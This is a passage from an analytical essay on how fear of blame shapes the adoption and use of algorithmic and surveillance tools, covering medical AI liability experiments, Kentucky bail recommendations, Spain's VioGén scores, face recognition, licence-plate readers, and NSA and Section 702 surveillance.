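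In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table shows average ratings of how reasonable a decision was, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

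| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat study | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the larger dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

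In 2020, among doctors who gave the same dose, those who went against the AI scored 1.22 points lower, whichever dose it was. Departing from the standard dose lowered a doctor's score by only 0.68 points. The repeat study found the same pattern among US adults, but going against the AI lowered the score by 0.42 points, about a third as much. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the original result held up over time. The direction of the effect did hold up, but the smaller penalty gives doctors less reason to follow advice they distrust.

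Knowing the outcome may explain some of the penalty. The patient always came to harm, so participants who read that the doctor had rejected the advice could infer that the advice had been right. Once the program is in use, a doctor who expects jurors to reason this way may feel pressure to follow it, even if that means accepting a recommendation she thinks is wrong or reporting a bleed she does not believe is there.

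These experiments vary what an AI advised, whether the doctor followed it, or how the doctor used it, but none tests a hospital that left an available AI switched off. The condition without AI in the 2025 study comes closest, but that study did not compare a hospital that had no program with one that had a program and didn't use it. Tobia and colleagues write that their study has "nothing to say" about the liability of doctors who received no AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues leave open whether hospitals should adopt such tools to limit their liability. The experiments therefore support the claim that people blame doctors for ignoring a correct warning, but not yet the claim that people blame a hospital for choosing not to use an AI that could have given one.

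### Whether the law will require AI

Some legal scholars expect courts to take that further step. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predict that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of medicine. Under the standard of care, if a competent doctor could get a better diagnosis from a machine, a doctor who relies on personal judgement alone begins to look careless, as the tug owners did without radios.

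Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau think this could eventually harm patients, even if each hospital acts sensibly to protect itself. Doctors who risk a lawsuit whenever they overrule the machine will stop overruling it, and over the years they will lose the skill to do so. Diseases, patients and equipment change, so an accurate machine can become less accurate over time. By then, there may be too few doctors able to notice its errors or supply the independent diagnoses needed to retrain it.

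One reply is that malpractice law changes slowly. American courts usually protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession, even an old-fashioned one. English law gives similar protection under *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was injured during electroconvulsive therapy because doctors had neither restrained him nor given him a relaxant. They were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. As long as respectable doctors continue to diagnose without AI, these rules should shield others who do the same.

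Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that since the 1997 decision in *Bolitho*, English courts can reject medical opinion supporting a doctor if it has no logical basis. In a 1999 case, a court rejected such an opinion where a doctor had not referred a patient for available diagnostic tests, because even a small chance of very serious harm made that decision indefensible. An English hospital that left an AI program off could therefore lose a negligence case even if some experts supported its decision.

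Berz nevertheless denies that better average accuracy is enough to create a duty. A program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. Programs can also fail badly outside the conditions in which their makers tested them, and doctors often can't tell when that is happening. Adopting a program also takes work. England's National Health Service lists 29 steps for introducing such a tool and considers 20 of them legally necessary.

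The comparison between doctor and machine matters less for tools that only give a second opinion, such as scan-reading programs. To decide whether a hospital was careless not to use one, a court would need to know how radiologists perform with and without it, including the delays from false alarms.

Berz proposes that doctors should have a duty to use an AI tool if they have enough information about its purpose, training data and weaknesses to judge when to trust it, and if it has been recommended by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service. A doctor who then did not use the tool would have to explain why. Good reasons would be that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient had refused, but general unease would not be enough.

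Courts have not settled the matter. Tacconelli and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still used hypothetical cases because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. Tobia and colleagues expect the pressure to use AI to grow as it becomes more common, because participants in their study tended to judge as reasonable what they thought most doctors would do. If they are right, hospitals that adopt a program to protect themselves will make it riskier for others to go without one, whether or not the program helps patients.

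The head of radiology would fare better under Berz's proposal. It accepts evidence that a tool suits a hospital's own patients poorly as a proper reason not to use it, so her three-month trial could be her defence even if a national body had recommended the program. A manager who simply disliked the alerts would not have that defence. A court that applied this rule would give managers a reason to run the rigorous trials that fear of blame discouraged in the worked model.

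## Policing: risk scores, face recognition and number-plate cameras

Judges and police officers face a more lopsided version of the hospital's problem. If a judge releases a defendant who then attacks someone, reporters can find out who signed the release, but if the judge jails a defendant who would have caused no trouble, nobody learns of the mistake.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The man could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. The court cannot find out how he would have behaved if released, whereas a hospital can run an unused program on a stored scan to see what it would have found.

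### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The economist Alex Albright used a 2011 change in Kentucky law to measure how judges respond when somebody else shares the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that period, court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist that included past convictions and missed court dates. They could then tell the judge by phone whether the risk of rearrest or failure to appear was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

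From June 2011, the law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

With the recommendation, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. The recommendation followed automatically from a risk level judges could already hear, so it should have changed nothing if they used the scores only to predict behaviour.

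The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which may explain part of that rise. Albright therefore compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical but got no recommendation. Before the law, judges were 6.5 points more lenient towards defendants just below the cut-off. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the lower bound of the estimate to 4.6 points.

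Another check used people arrested for minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so the label gave them almost no new information.

| Defendants | Released without money, for comparison | Increase due to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | Up to 15 points |
| Close to the high-risk cut-off | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points |
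| Minor offence, no risk factors | 66% | About 15 points |

Albright explains the change with a model in which judges care only about damage to their reputation. A judge demands money when

(chance that the defendant stays in jail) × (cost to the judge of jailing someone) < (chance of misconduct if released) × (cost to the judge of that misconduct)

Suppose that half of the defendants asked for bail money stay in jail, and that a judge receives 1 unit of criticism for each of those jailed and 10 units for each released defendant who commits misconduct. The judge will then demand money from anyone with more than a 5% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation to release lets the judge pass half of the blame to the legislature, misconduct brings the judge only 5 units of criticism and the threshold rises to 10%. The judge now releases defendants with a 5% to 10% chance of misconduct without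 asking for money, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

The study measured bail decisions, not blame, and judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a killing, a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. On the study's web page, Albright describes the finding more cautiously, as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

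*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges who face partisan elections, provides stronger evidence that judges fear blame. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct before trial barely changed, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public. Albright also cites a study in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

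These effects do not necessarily change how many people are in jail. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms in Kentucky and Virginia meant to keep low-risk offenders out of jail had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Some defendants whom Kentucky's judges released without requiring bail money might have paid it and gone home anyway.

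McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that decision-makers follow a recommendation too readily if they face personal consequences for errors made against it. In that case, they argue, designers of such tools should less often issue the recommendation that is risky to defy, and should give no advice where the algorithm is least certain.

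### Spain's scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use a risk score to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports a violent partner. An officer asks her a set of questions, including whether the man has shown controlling behaviour, and software called VioGén converts the answers into a risk level. The officer can raise that level.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, went free the next day, and stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

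Officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that this figure rests on limited data. It is still high compared with one trial of an American bail tool, in which judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026).

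Officers who fear blame for missing a danger should raise scores often, since asking for more protection would look careful whatever happened next. They rarely do so. According to audit findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they raise scores even less often when they feel overworked, which suggests that workload matters more. Leaving a low score unchanged may also protect an officer, who can point to the ministry's software rather than defend a personal hunch. But officers who simply agreed with the software would also leave its scores unchanged, so the 95% figure cannot show how many were protecting themselves.

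AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* reports that 247 women have been killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Judging the scores would also require knowing how many women with the same ratings came to no harm. The Star reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

The deaths led to criticism of the scores and of officers' reliance on them, but to little pressure to abandon the system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found that nobody outside the far right thought things would be better without it. Gemma Galdon, who ran Eticas, wanted independent audits, arguing that without them the ministry could not dismiss the killing of a woman with a low score as "an anecdote". Eticas (2024) says it offered the interior ministry a free, confidential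 internal audit, which never took place. In the worked model, a tool protects its owner best when reviewers don't know how well it works. This could explain why the ministry didn't take up the offer, though it may have had other reasons.

Police can also want a better tool because the existing one is bad, even if they don't fear an inquiry. British officers assess domestic abuse with a checklist called DASH. The Centre for Economic Performance studied 16,203 cases and found 1,917 repeat attacks. DASH had failed to identify the attacker as high risk in 1,702 of them.

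### Face recognition in London

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In June 2026, Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, announced plans to use more of it. He said that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals" (AFP, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). He also warned that new legislation could hold the technology back (Computer Weekly, *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion*, 2026).

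Rowley may have been sincere, but by saying "not allowed" he also placed responsibility for any later failure on lawmakers. If Parliament restricts the cameras and a wanted man then attacks someone, the police can say that they asked for the tool and lawmakers refused. That defence would be weaker if their chief had said nothing beforehand.

SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports on a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. One person arrested, a registered sex offender, received a two-year prison sentence. The arrests show that the cameras find some wanted people, but judging the benefit also requires knowing how many of the 173 the police would have caught anyway and how many other people officers stopped because of a wrong match.

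The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using face recognition until Parliament has passed a law on it, and points to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match. His case differs from that of the man who spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail, because the victim of a wrong match can prove the error by showing that the two faces belong to different people, and can tell a reporter or a court what went wrong. This makes blame for using the technology much more likely than blame for a needless detention. In November, a British minister promised new laws on the cameras, and TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* quotes the government's admission that "we have to use it proportionately".

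### Austin switches off its plate readers

Number-plate cameras, which Americans call license plate readers, photograph passing vehicles and alert police to plates linked to crimes. They also store the images, so officers can look up where a car has been. Flock Safety, the most prominent company in the American market, told Axios that it had more than 120,000 cameras across the country (*Behind Austin's Flock blowback*, 2026).

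Austin, Texas, had 40 fixed number-plate cameras and nearly 500 mounted on vehicles. A city audit counted about 75 million scans, which led to 165 arrests, 133 prosecutions and the discovery of one missing person, according to FOX 7 Austin's *License plate readers in Austin will end after privacy concerns*. The Austin Office of the City Auditor found in its May 2025 report, *APD License Plate Reader*, that the police generally complied with the rules, but advised changing the contract with Flock to rule out unauthorised data sharing.

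The following month, dozens of residents came to City Hall to oppose the cameras. The city manager, T.C. Broadnax, withdrew a proposal to continue the programme (Community Impact, *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback*, 2025), and the programme ended.

In May 2026, three teenagers allegedly shot four people at locations across Austin, prompting a 24-hour search. Police in Manor, a small neighbouring city, found the suspects' stolen car with their own plate readers about 45 minutes after Austin asked them to look for it. Axios' *Austin mayor backs license plate readers after shootings* (2026) quotes Austin's police chief, Lisa Davis, as saying that readers "could have helped" find the suspects sooner. The mayor, Kirk Watson, said in a written statement, "We need to give our law enforcement professionals the tools they need". KUT News' *After shooting spree,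 Austin City Council members reconsider license plate readers* (2026) reports that he wanted the cameras back.

Davis's claim was reasonable. How much time the cameras would have saved depends on when her officers knew which car to look for and whether it passed a camera. The suspects had allegedly stolen at least three cars. Others made less careful claims. Flock contrasted Austin with Manor, a city of about 20,000 people, in a statement quoted in Police1's *Austin mayor, top cop*: "Manor PD located the suspects almost immediately. The spree ended." A retired officer told Fox News that the city council had "handcuffed" the police.

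After a man killed three people outside a Target store in North Austin, emergency calls and a police air unit helped officers find him that afternoon. Although they found him without using plate readers, Davis said the cameras would also have helped, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Hays County grapples with eliminating license plate readers*.

In August 2026, a California television station ran a report by Henry Lee under the headline *El Cerrito slaying happened days after last license-plate cameras removed*. Police thought the killer had probably chosen the victim deliberately. A number-plate camera might help trace such a killer's car but is much less likely to prevent the shooting, and people who see only the headline may not notice the difference.

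Mike Siegel, an Austin council member who had opposed the cameras, did not accept the mayor's argument. He said he would discuss the cameras but did not want technologies "that make us less safe, overall". He pointed out that data from plate readers had been linked to wrongful arrests and immigration enforcement.

### The backlash in August 2026

Many nearby cities dropped their cameras that summer, which suggests that fear of another Austin was not the strongest pressure on them. Just over 200 American cities and counties have ended contracts with Flock since 2021, more than 90 of them in August alone, according to figures from the campaign group Secure Justice in Smalley (2026), *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. Florida barred plate readers from state highways, and the governor of Texas blocked state money for Flock cameras.

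Much of the anger concerned misuse by police. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony charges over Flock data, and an officer in Temple, Texas, resigned after an investigation into unauthorised use. Chandler, Arizona, gave up 40 cameras. The city's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) reported that a routine audit had found use of the system "that could not be explained through standard police action".

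The cameras' mistakes also harmed identifiable people. An audit in Los Angeles found that in two months police had investigated 161 car owners after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. In the American city of Plymouth, the cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist, who described the result in Feder (2026), *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*. The city cancelled its contract, and the police chief unplugged the cameras himself.

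Manor's cameras had found the Austin suspects in May, so its police chief, Ryan Phipps, had better evidence of their value than most people. He still ended the programme, concluding in KUT News' *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras* (2026) that "the trust of my community is worth more than that camera". He complained that "it seemed like it was always on us", because residents expected his officers to defend the company and explain other forces' abuses.

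Phipps thought the cameras worked and gave them up partly because of blame for using them. That is close to a defensive decision but not quite one, because police depend on residents to report crimes and give evidence, and a chief who loses their trust may solve fewer cases even with a better camera. Chris Noble, the police chief in nearby Elgin, made a similar judgement in a memo to his mayor and city manager, writing that the actions of a few people in law enforcement "have stained this investigative tool; irreparably, I fear".

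### Whether blame explains why police buy cameras

Staff shortages can explain why police bought plate readers, even without fear of blame. Before Austin switched off its plate readers, Assistant Chief Sheldon Askew told the council that the department did not have enough officers to do its job without such technology. The police union also said they helped when staffing was low. Both arguments were made before the May shootings and would make sense even if no one ever reviewed the department's decisions.

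Funding and the camera supplier also influenced adoption. Smalley reports that a Texas agency quietly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on a network of Flock cameras. Once a city has the cameras, the supplier can offer it other products. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees police in the Californian city, warned that new proposals would put plate readers, fixed cameras, community video and drones on one company's platform. To change supplier, the city would then have to replace almost all of these systems at once.

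Many chiefs also sincerely believe in the tool. Smith (2026) reports in *Columbia police defend Flock cameras after technology aids downtown shooting arrests* that police in Columbia, Missouri, credited Flock with a major role in identifying suspects after a shooting on 31 October. Officers who regularly see such cases have good reason to value the cameras, though they are less likely to see the downsides for everybody else.

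Blame seems to matter more when a city reconsiders. The Austin Chronicle's *Austin rejects mass surveillance amid mass deportations* reports that between 75% and 93% of large American cities had plate readers when Austin gave up its own. Austin's council therefore had to defend an unusual choice after the shootings. By the end of August 2026, a council that cancelled could point to dozens of others that had done the same. Scharfstein and Stein's model of herd behaviour predicts that this would make cancelling safer for council members, even if they had learned nothing new about the cameras. They probably had, though, because the scandals showed how easily officers could misuse the data.

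Some chiefs left the choice to politicians. Elgin's police stopped using their nine cameras until elected officials decided what was best for the community. In Round Rock, which kept its 43 cameras, Chief Allen Banks spoke of "an obligation to take care of our community", but said he would continue unless the city council told him to stop. As with the bail recommendations in Kentucky, when elected officials make the decision, the people who carry it out can blame them if a shooting goes unsolved or an officer uses the cameras to stalk someone.

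## Intelligence agencies: missed attacks, false alarms and mass data collection

Intelligence agencies, like the police, face blame for both missed threats and false alarms, but a single missed attack can kill thousands of people, and secrecy hides most false alarms from the public. In little more than a year, American agencies made one famous mistake of each kind.

### Two failures that called for opposite remedies

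On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Several agencies had held evidence about some of the hijackers but had not put it together, and critics blamed them for that failure. In October 2002, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. This time, critics said that analysts had made too many connections, reading weak and ambiguous reports as parts of one pattern.

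US intelligence agencies missed the September 2001 attacks, then raised a false alarm about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Taking faint signs more seriously would help analysts avoid another miss, but it conflicts with demanding stronger evidence to avoid another false alarm. Analysts can't do both unless they get better evidence or become better at interpreting it.

Critics also changed their minds about sharing information. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), recount that reformers pressed agencies to pool their data after 2001 and criticised the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a shared network. A soldier at a remote post in Iraq later copied thousands of confidential documents from SIPRNet, and WikiLeaks released them in 2010. After that, the CIA's refusal to join looked wise.

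### How blame moves the warning threshold

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers call this alternating criticism "accountability ping-pong". After a miss, an agency lowers its warning threshold to satisfy its critics. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for crying wolf. To repair that reputation, it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. The agency changes which mistakes it makes without getting better at telling threats from noise.

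Their example is predicting which authoritarian regimes are unstable. Some regimes look unstable and are, but others give ambiguous or misleading signs, and no threshold can sort those correctly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agency assesses 100 unstable regimes and 100 stable ones, and the strength of the warning signs follows a bell curve in each group.

| Agency | Unstable regimes it warns about | Stable regimes it warns about | Total mistakes |
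|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, after blame for a false alarm | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Low threshold, after blame for a miss | 84 | 50 | 66 |
| Better at telling the two groups apart | 84 | 16 | 32 |

Tetlock and Mellers plot such results on a graph, with the hit rate (the share of real threats that bring a warning) on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. A perfect forecaster would be in the top left corner, and people who guess would fall along the diagonal. The agencies in the first two rows of the table are equally skilled, so they would be at different points on the same curve, and the agency in the third row would be on a higher one. Tetlock and Mellers think real agencies could reach a higher curve by scoring the accuracy of their forecasts, but they call every line except the diagonal on their graph of possible improvement "purely speculative". Nobody knows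 which curve American agencies are on or how much better they could do.

The cycle is also a hypothesis, since Tetlock and Mellers do not measure any agency's threshold before and after a scandal. The Iraq mistake followed the 2001 miss, as the cycle predicts, but analysts also relied on bad sources, and political leaders were eager for evidence against Iraq. Lowering the threshold after 2001 may also have been sensible. If the attacks showed that terrorism was more likely or more deadly than officials had thought, the worked model's threshold formula would justify acting on weaker evidence, even if nobody feared blame.

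Politicians can make the pressure extreme, since few would admit to tolerating any chance of missing a radioactive bomb in an American city. Tetlock and Mellers point out that zero tolerance for misses, taken literally, would require unlimited tolerance of false alarms. An agency that acted on every threat with a 1% chance of being real would be wrong about 99 times for each time it was right.

Analysts can also protect themselves by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, write that most intelligence estimates use words such as "might" and "possibly", which readers interpret very differently. An estimate that North Korea will probably continue as before but could change sharply will look right whatever happens, and is less useful to a president who has to decide what to do. Tetlock and Mellers also describe a defence they call "I-made-the-right-mistake",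 in which an analyst who exaggerated a threat says that underestimating an enemy would have been much worse. That may be true, but leaders need to know how likely the threat is before they can decide which mistake to risk.

Two former CIA officials, Lowenthal and Marks (2015), take the opposing view in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?*, arguing that agencies have little room to improve. They cite a review which found that American intelligence had been right about three times in four. They want Congress to accept some errors, because analysts who fear public attack will not take intellectual risks. But an overall success rate reveals little about the threshold. The agencies in the first two rows of the table are both right 67% of the time, although one misses half of the unstable regimes and the other only 16%.

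### A government lawyer's account

In 2003 and 2004, Jack Goldsmith led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows. In *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he describes officials who read long lists of threats every day and expected the public to blame them for any attack they failed to stop. When Goldsmith said he could find no legal basis for one counterterrorism measure, David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, told him that the blood of the people who died in the next attack would be on his hands.

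Goldsmith also describes the opposite fear, officials' worry that investigators and courts would later punish them for aggressive acts that government lawyers had approved. He writes of "cycles of timidity and aggression", in which the public demands bold action after an attack and punishes officials for it once the danger seems to have passed. This pattern resembles the threshold cycle, but it concerns what officials dare to do as well as what analysts believe.

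Goldsmith's account is good evidence that people inside the government used the prospect of blame to pressure each other, but weaker evidence that fear of blame determined what the government did. Goldsmith often clashed with Addington, who may have sincerely believed that people would die. Goldsmith also withdrew an earlier legal opinion on interrogation that he considered badly reasoned, so the pressure did not always work on him.

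### Collecting records of almost every American's calls

In late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting telephone records in bulk under the president's authority. From 2006, a secret court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covers obtaining business records. Certain phone companies gave the NSA a record of nearly every call, showing the two numbers, the time and the length, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

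An analyst could search for a phone number only if one of 22 officials agreed there was reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see which numbers had been in contact with it, which numbers those had been in contact with, and so on for three steps. If every phone had contact with 100 others and no contacts overlapped, three steps from one suspect would reach about a million phones.

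In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press. Later that month the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, defended it before the House Intelligence Committee, saying he would much rather be debating the programme than "trying to explain how we failed to prevent another 9/11". He was comparing the blame he faced for using a capability with the blame he expected for not having used it. He also said that this programme and another, together with other intelligence, had helped to prevent more than 50 possible terrorist events, so he may also have believed that it saved lives.

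Officials argued that the records might have prevented the 2001 attacks. In early 2000, the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker who was calling from San Diego. The NSA didn't have his number and didn't know he was in the United States. With a database of American calls, officials said, it could have looked up the safe house's number and found him.

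### What the oversight board found

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with members from both parties, examined the programme using classified documents. The government had given it a list of 54 successes for the two surveillance programmes, and 12 of those successes involved the phone records. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sorted those 12 by what the records had contributed, counting some cases more than once.

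| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 |
| Supplied numbers quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Helped to discover or stop a plot | 0 |

The best-known success involved a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, which the NSA discovered by monitoring the emails of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records later supplied an unknown number for one of the plotters, but the FBI already knew about him. The only unknown suspect the phone records identified was a man in San Diego who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group and was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, though, and his number had already come up in other investigations.

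PCLOB also rejected the argument about al-Mihdhar. By early 2000 the CIA knew who he was and that he had a visa for the United States, but it did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. And since the NSA knew the number of the safe house in Yemen, the government could have asked phone companies for records of any calls to it from the United States. The bulk database could have helped, but so could this much smaller request. Officials who cited the attacks as proof that they needed the database overlooked a capability that the government already had and did not use.

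Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if no burglar has come yet. This is fair for rare disasters, because seven years without a success is weak evidence against a programme if there were few attacks to stop. But there had been some attacks to stop, and the programme gave no warning of an attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day in 2009, a failed car bomb in Times Square, or the subway plot. The board's majority concluded that the programme should end.

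Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed. Brand thought the safeguards made the intrusion on privacy small, and that fast access to old records could be critical in responding to a future plot. She quoted Goldsmith's phrase about timidity and aggression, and predicted that after another large attack "the public will engage in recriminations" against the agencies. Cook warned that criticising officials years later would discourage them from acting, and that if they did not act, the public would blame them for the next attack. But she agreed the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. All five recommended immediate limits, including a search of two steps instead of three.

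### How the phone programme ended

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with phone companies and let the NSA request those within two steps of a suspect. Legislators could answer both kinds of critic because they had ended bulk collection but left the agency with a similar tool.

The replacement still collected many records. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that opposed the programme, cited official figures showing the number of call and text records rose from 151 million in 2016 to 534 million in 2017. In 2018, according to the trade publication FCW, the NSA collected more than 434 million records by targeting just 11 people, or about 39 million per target, although some were duplicates.

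The benefits were small. The NSA produced 15 intelligence reports using the records between 2015 and 2019, according to Setzer (2020) in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to check on a person and take no further action, and the other led to an investigation. In its report on the replacement, PCLOB put the cost at more than $100 million over three years. The NSA also kept receiving records with errors, and PCLOB counted about a dozen notices to the surveillance court about such problems. The NSA stopped the collection in early 2019 and deleted the records.

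Agencies can therefore give up a tool they once defended as vital. By 2019 the NSA had several years of evidence that the replacement program produced little useful intelligence, and errors in the data exposed the agency to blame for using it. But the administration asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent. Keeping an unused power has almost no downside for a president, whereas a president who gives it up may have to explain that decision after an attack. Congress did not agree on a renewal, and the authority lapsed in March 2020.

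### The fight over Section 702

The other surveillance programme that Snowden revealed has a stronger record and has lasted longer. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The other 42 successes on the government's 2013 list involved Section 702 but not the phone records. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025 and cites a government statement that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme.

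The dispute is mostly about Americans who communicate with those targets. Their messages also end up in the database, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. If an attacker's messages turned out to be there, reviewers would ask why nobody had read them, just as they would ask about a flag in a police file. Officials therefore have a reason to want easy searches, whether or not most searches are useful.

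In 2023, before the last renewal, a group of presidential advisers warned Congress that people might later judge a lapse in the law to be one of the worst intelligence failures of the age. The advisers were predicting blame for not using an available capability. Critics responded that the FBI had already misused the law by improperly searching for protesters and political donors. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress renewed the law for two years and wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into it.

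FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The fall suggests that the agency had been making many searches it didn't need, although it is hard to tell whether the FBI also gave up some useful ones.

In 2026 the threat of blame was not enough to secure another renewal of the surveillance law. In April, Congress extended it by ten days while members of both parties held out for a warrant rule (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). More short extensions followed. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to lead the intelligence agencies, and Democratic support collapsed. A temporary extension failed "in bipartisan fashion" (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the law expired for the first time on 12 June.

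The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, and it can continue until 17 March 2027. A legislator who voted against renewal in June could therefore expect the agencies to keep using the capability for another nine months. Voting no was much safer than it would have been if collection had ended the next day, so the vote is weak evidence that Congress no longer fears blame for a missed attack.

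As the March date approaches, officials have repeated their warnings, with the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA writing to Congress in November that delay would put lives at risk. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected "a very different 702" next year, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

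### Why governments may want too much of some measures

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (2007), by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, uses a formal model to explain how governments can end up with counterterrorism measures that do little for public safety. In the model, a government that wants to be re-elected divides its resources between measures that voters can see, such as airport checks, and measures they can't, such as placing informers in terrorist groups. Voters can reward only the effort they see, so the government spends more on visible measures than would be best for the public. Terrorists, meanwhile, can respond to heavy protection in one place by attacking somewhere else.

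Suppose that spending $100 million on informers would reduce the chance of an attack by five percentage points, while spending it on airport checks would reduce it by two. The public would be safer with informers. But if an attack happened anyway, the government would have little to show voters for money spent on informers, whereas it could point to the queues at airport checks as evidence that it had acted.

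This model fits airport security better than it fits the NSA's collection of phone records. Voters did not know about that programme until 2013, so it could not have won their approval before then. The model fits better once a programme is public, as Section 702 is now, because voters can see who supported it.

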